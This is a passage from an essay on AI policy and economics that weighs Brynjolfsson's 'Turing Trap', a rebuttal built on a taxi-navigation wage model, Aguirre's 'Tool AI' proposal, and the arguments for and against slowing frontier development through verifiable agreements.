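Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, objects to aiming for human-level AI because a machine that imitates workers can substitute for them, which weakens their bargaining position. He contrasts this with machines that complement workers by letting them do something new, such as a bulldozer, whose driver earns far more than a man with a shovel. If machines could replace most people, those people would depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners and could not insist on a share of what the machines produced.

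He also thinks imitation is unambitious. If Daedalus, the legendary inventor, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new things, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

Brynjolfsson argues that people build machines that imitate humans because it is convenient. Engineers know that the task is possible, since a person already does it. Managers can swap a machine for a worker without redesigning the business. American tax law also favours this approach, since the top federal rate in 2021 was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson wants governments to correct such incentives and researchers to adopt benchmarks for things that no human could do alone.

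Some newer measures, by contrast, still use humans as the benchmark. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which a machine passes if it does a job and gets hired without revealing that it is a machine. For Mann, "transformative AI" arrives when machines can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. He prefers this concept to AGI, but it still relies on a test of imitation.

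In Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied to Brynjolfsson that automating one person's skill can extend everybody else's. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and digital maps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers' pay fell. But the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

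Their model, based on one by Daron Acemoglu, has two tasks, such as navigating and driving, and a firm can sell only as much as it completes of both. Before AI, only skilled workers can navigate well enough to be worth hiring, and their total pay is at most 1. Once AI navigates, anyone can drive, and total pay becomes

2α(1 − β)(1 − c),

where α is the number of workers for each skilled one, β is the share of output lost by splitting up the job, and c is the cost of the AI per unit of output. Suppose β is 0.4 and c is 0.2. With three workers for each skilled one, total pay is 2.88, almost three times the old maximum. If every worker was already skilled, α is 1 and total pay is 0.96, slightly less than they could have earned before. The same machine is a trap in one economy and an opportunity in the other.

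This is a good reply to anyone who thinks automation always hurts workers, but it works only while people still have the second task. Self-driving cars would take that task from the Uber drivers, and a machine that met AI Impacts' definition of HLMI would leave no task at which people were better or cheaper. The reply is therefore a much stronger defense of imitating people at some tasks than of human-level AI as a final goal.

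### Tools without autonomy

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would let companies build capable tools but not autonomous general systems. In the chapter "What are AGI and superintelligence?" of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he says there is no single human level and distinguishes several grades. "Human-competitive" AI does a broad range of tasks about as well as an average person, and "expert-competitive" AI does most tasks as well as an expert. Full AGI does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, without help or oversight, and can learn new ones.

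Aguirre proposes an alternative called "Tool AI", which combines human-competitive general AI with narrow systems that may be far better than people. It has to remain under guaranteed control, and it can include competent agents as long as they are narrow and controllable.

The obvious objection is that a tool can easily become an agent. A short program can prompt a chatbot for the next step, carry it out, report the result and repeat. Customers will want this, because an assistant that needs permission for every task saves them little time. A rule against autonomy would therefore have to cover both the model and the software around it, and it would be hardest to enforce for models that anyone can download. "Guaranteed" control is also a very high standard for systems whose behaviour even their developers can't fully predict.

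Aguirre's examples suggest how he could defend the proposal. A full AGI could help run a research hospital by reading every new paper, suggesting diagnoses and managing trials. It could also help a crime syndicate hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of people at once. The hospital already employs doctors who can supervise separate tools, so it would keep much of the benefit without full AGI. The syndicate gains more from AI that can work without human supervision, because each human accomplice must be paid and might go to the police.

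### Slowing down or carrying on

A developer could also keep the goal and approach it more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slowing frontier AI development. Anthropic's forecast put "powerful AI" months away at that point.

The case for slowing AI development is that safety work, laws and institutions take time, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo. One argument against it is that if AI will cure diseases, people it could have saved will die during any delay. Brynjolfsson, though worried about human-like AI, writes that the answer is "not to slow down technology" but to change what it is for.

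The disagreement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, hypothetically, that advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and that a one-year delay would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive. On average, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced that chance by more than 1 in 8,000. That reduction is so small that anyone who takes the risk seriously may find the choice easy. But whether a delay would achieve it may depend on whether companies spent the year testing and securing their systems or simply waited.

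A stronger objection, from those who fear falling behind, is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the less careful ones will soon have the most advanced systems, and the risk could rise. The same applies to countries. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but it also supports an agreement, since each side would have less to fear from stopping if it could verify that the others had stopped too.

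Such an agreement would need a threshold that inspectors could recognise. "Human-level AI" would be a poor one, because a company close to it could choose a definition it hadn't yet met, just as OpenAI and Microsoft could have disputed the AGI clause in their contract. A specific ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, would be a better threshold because inspectors could test for it.
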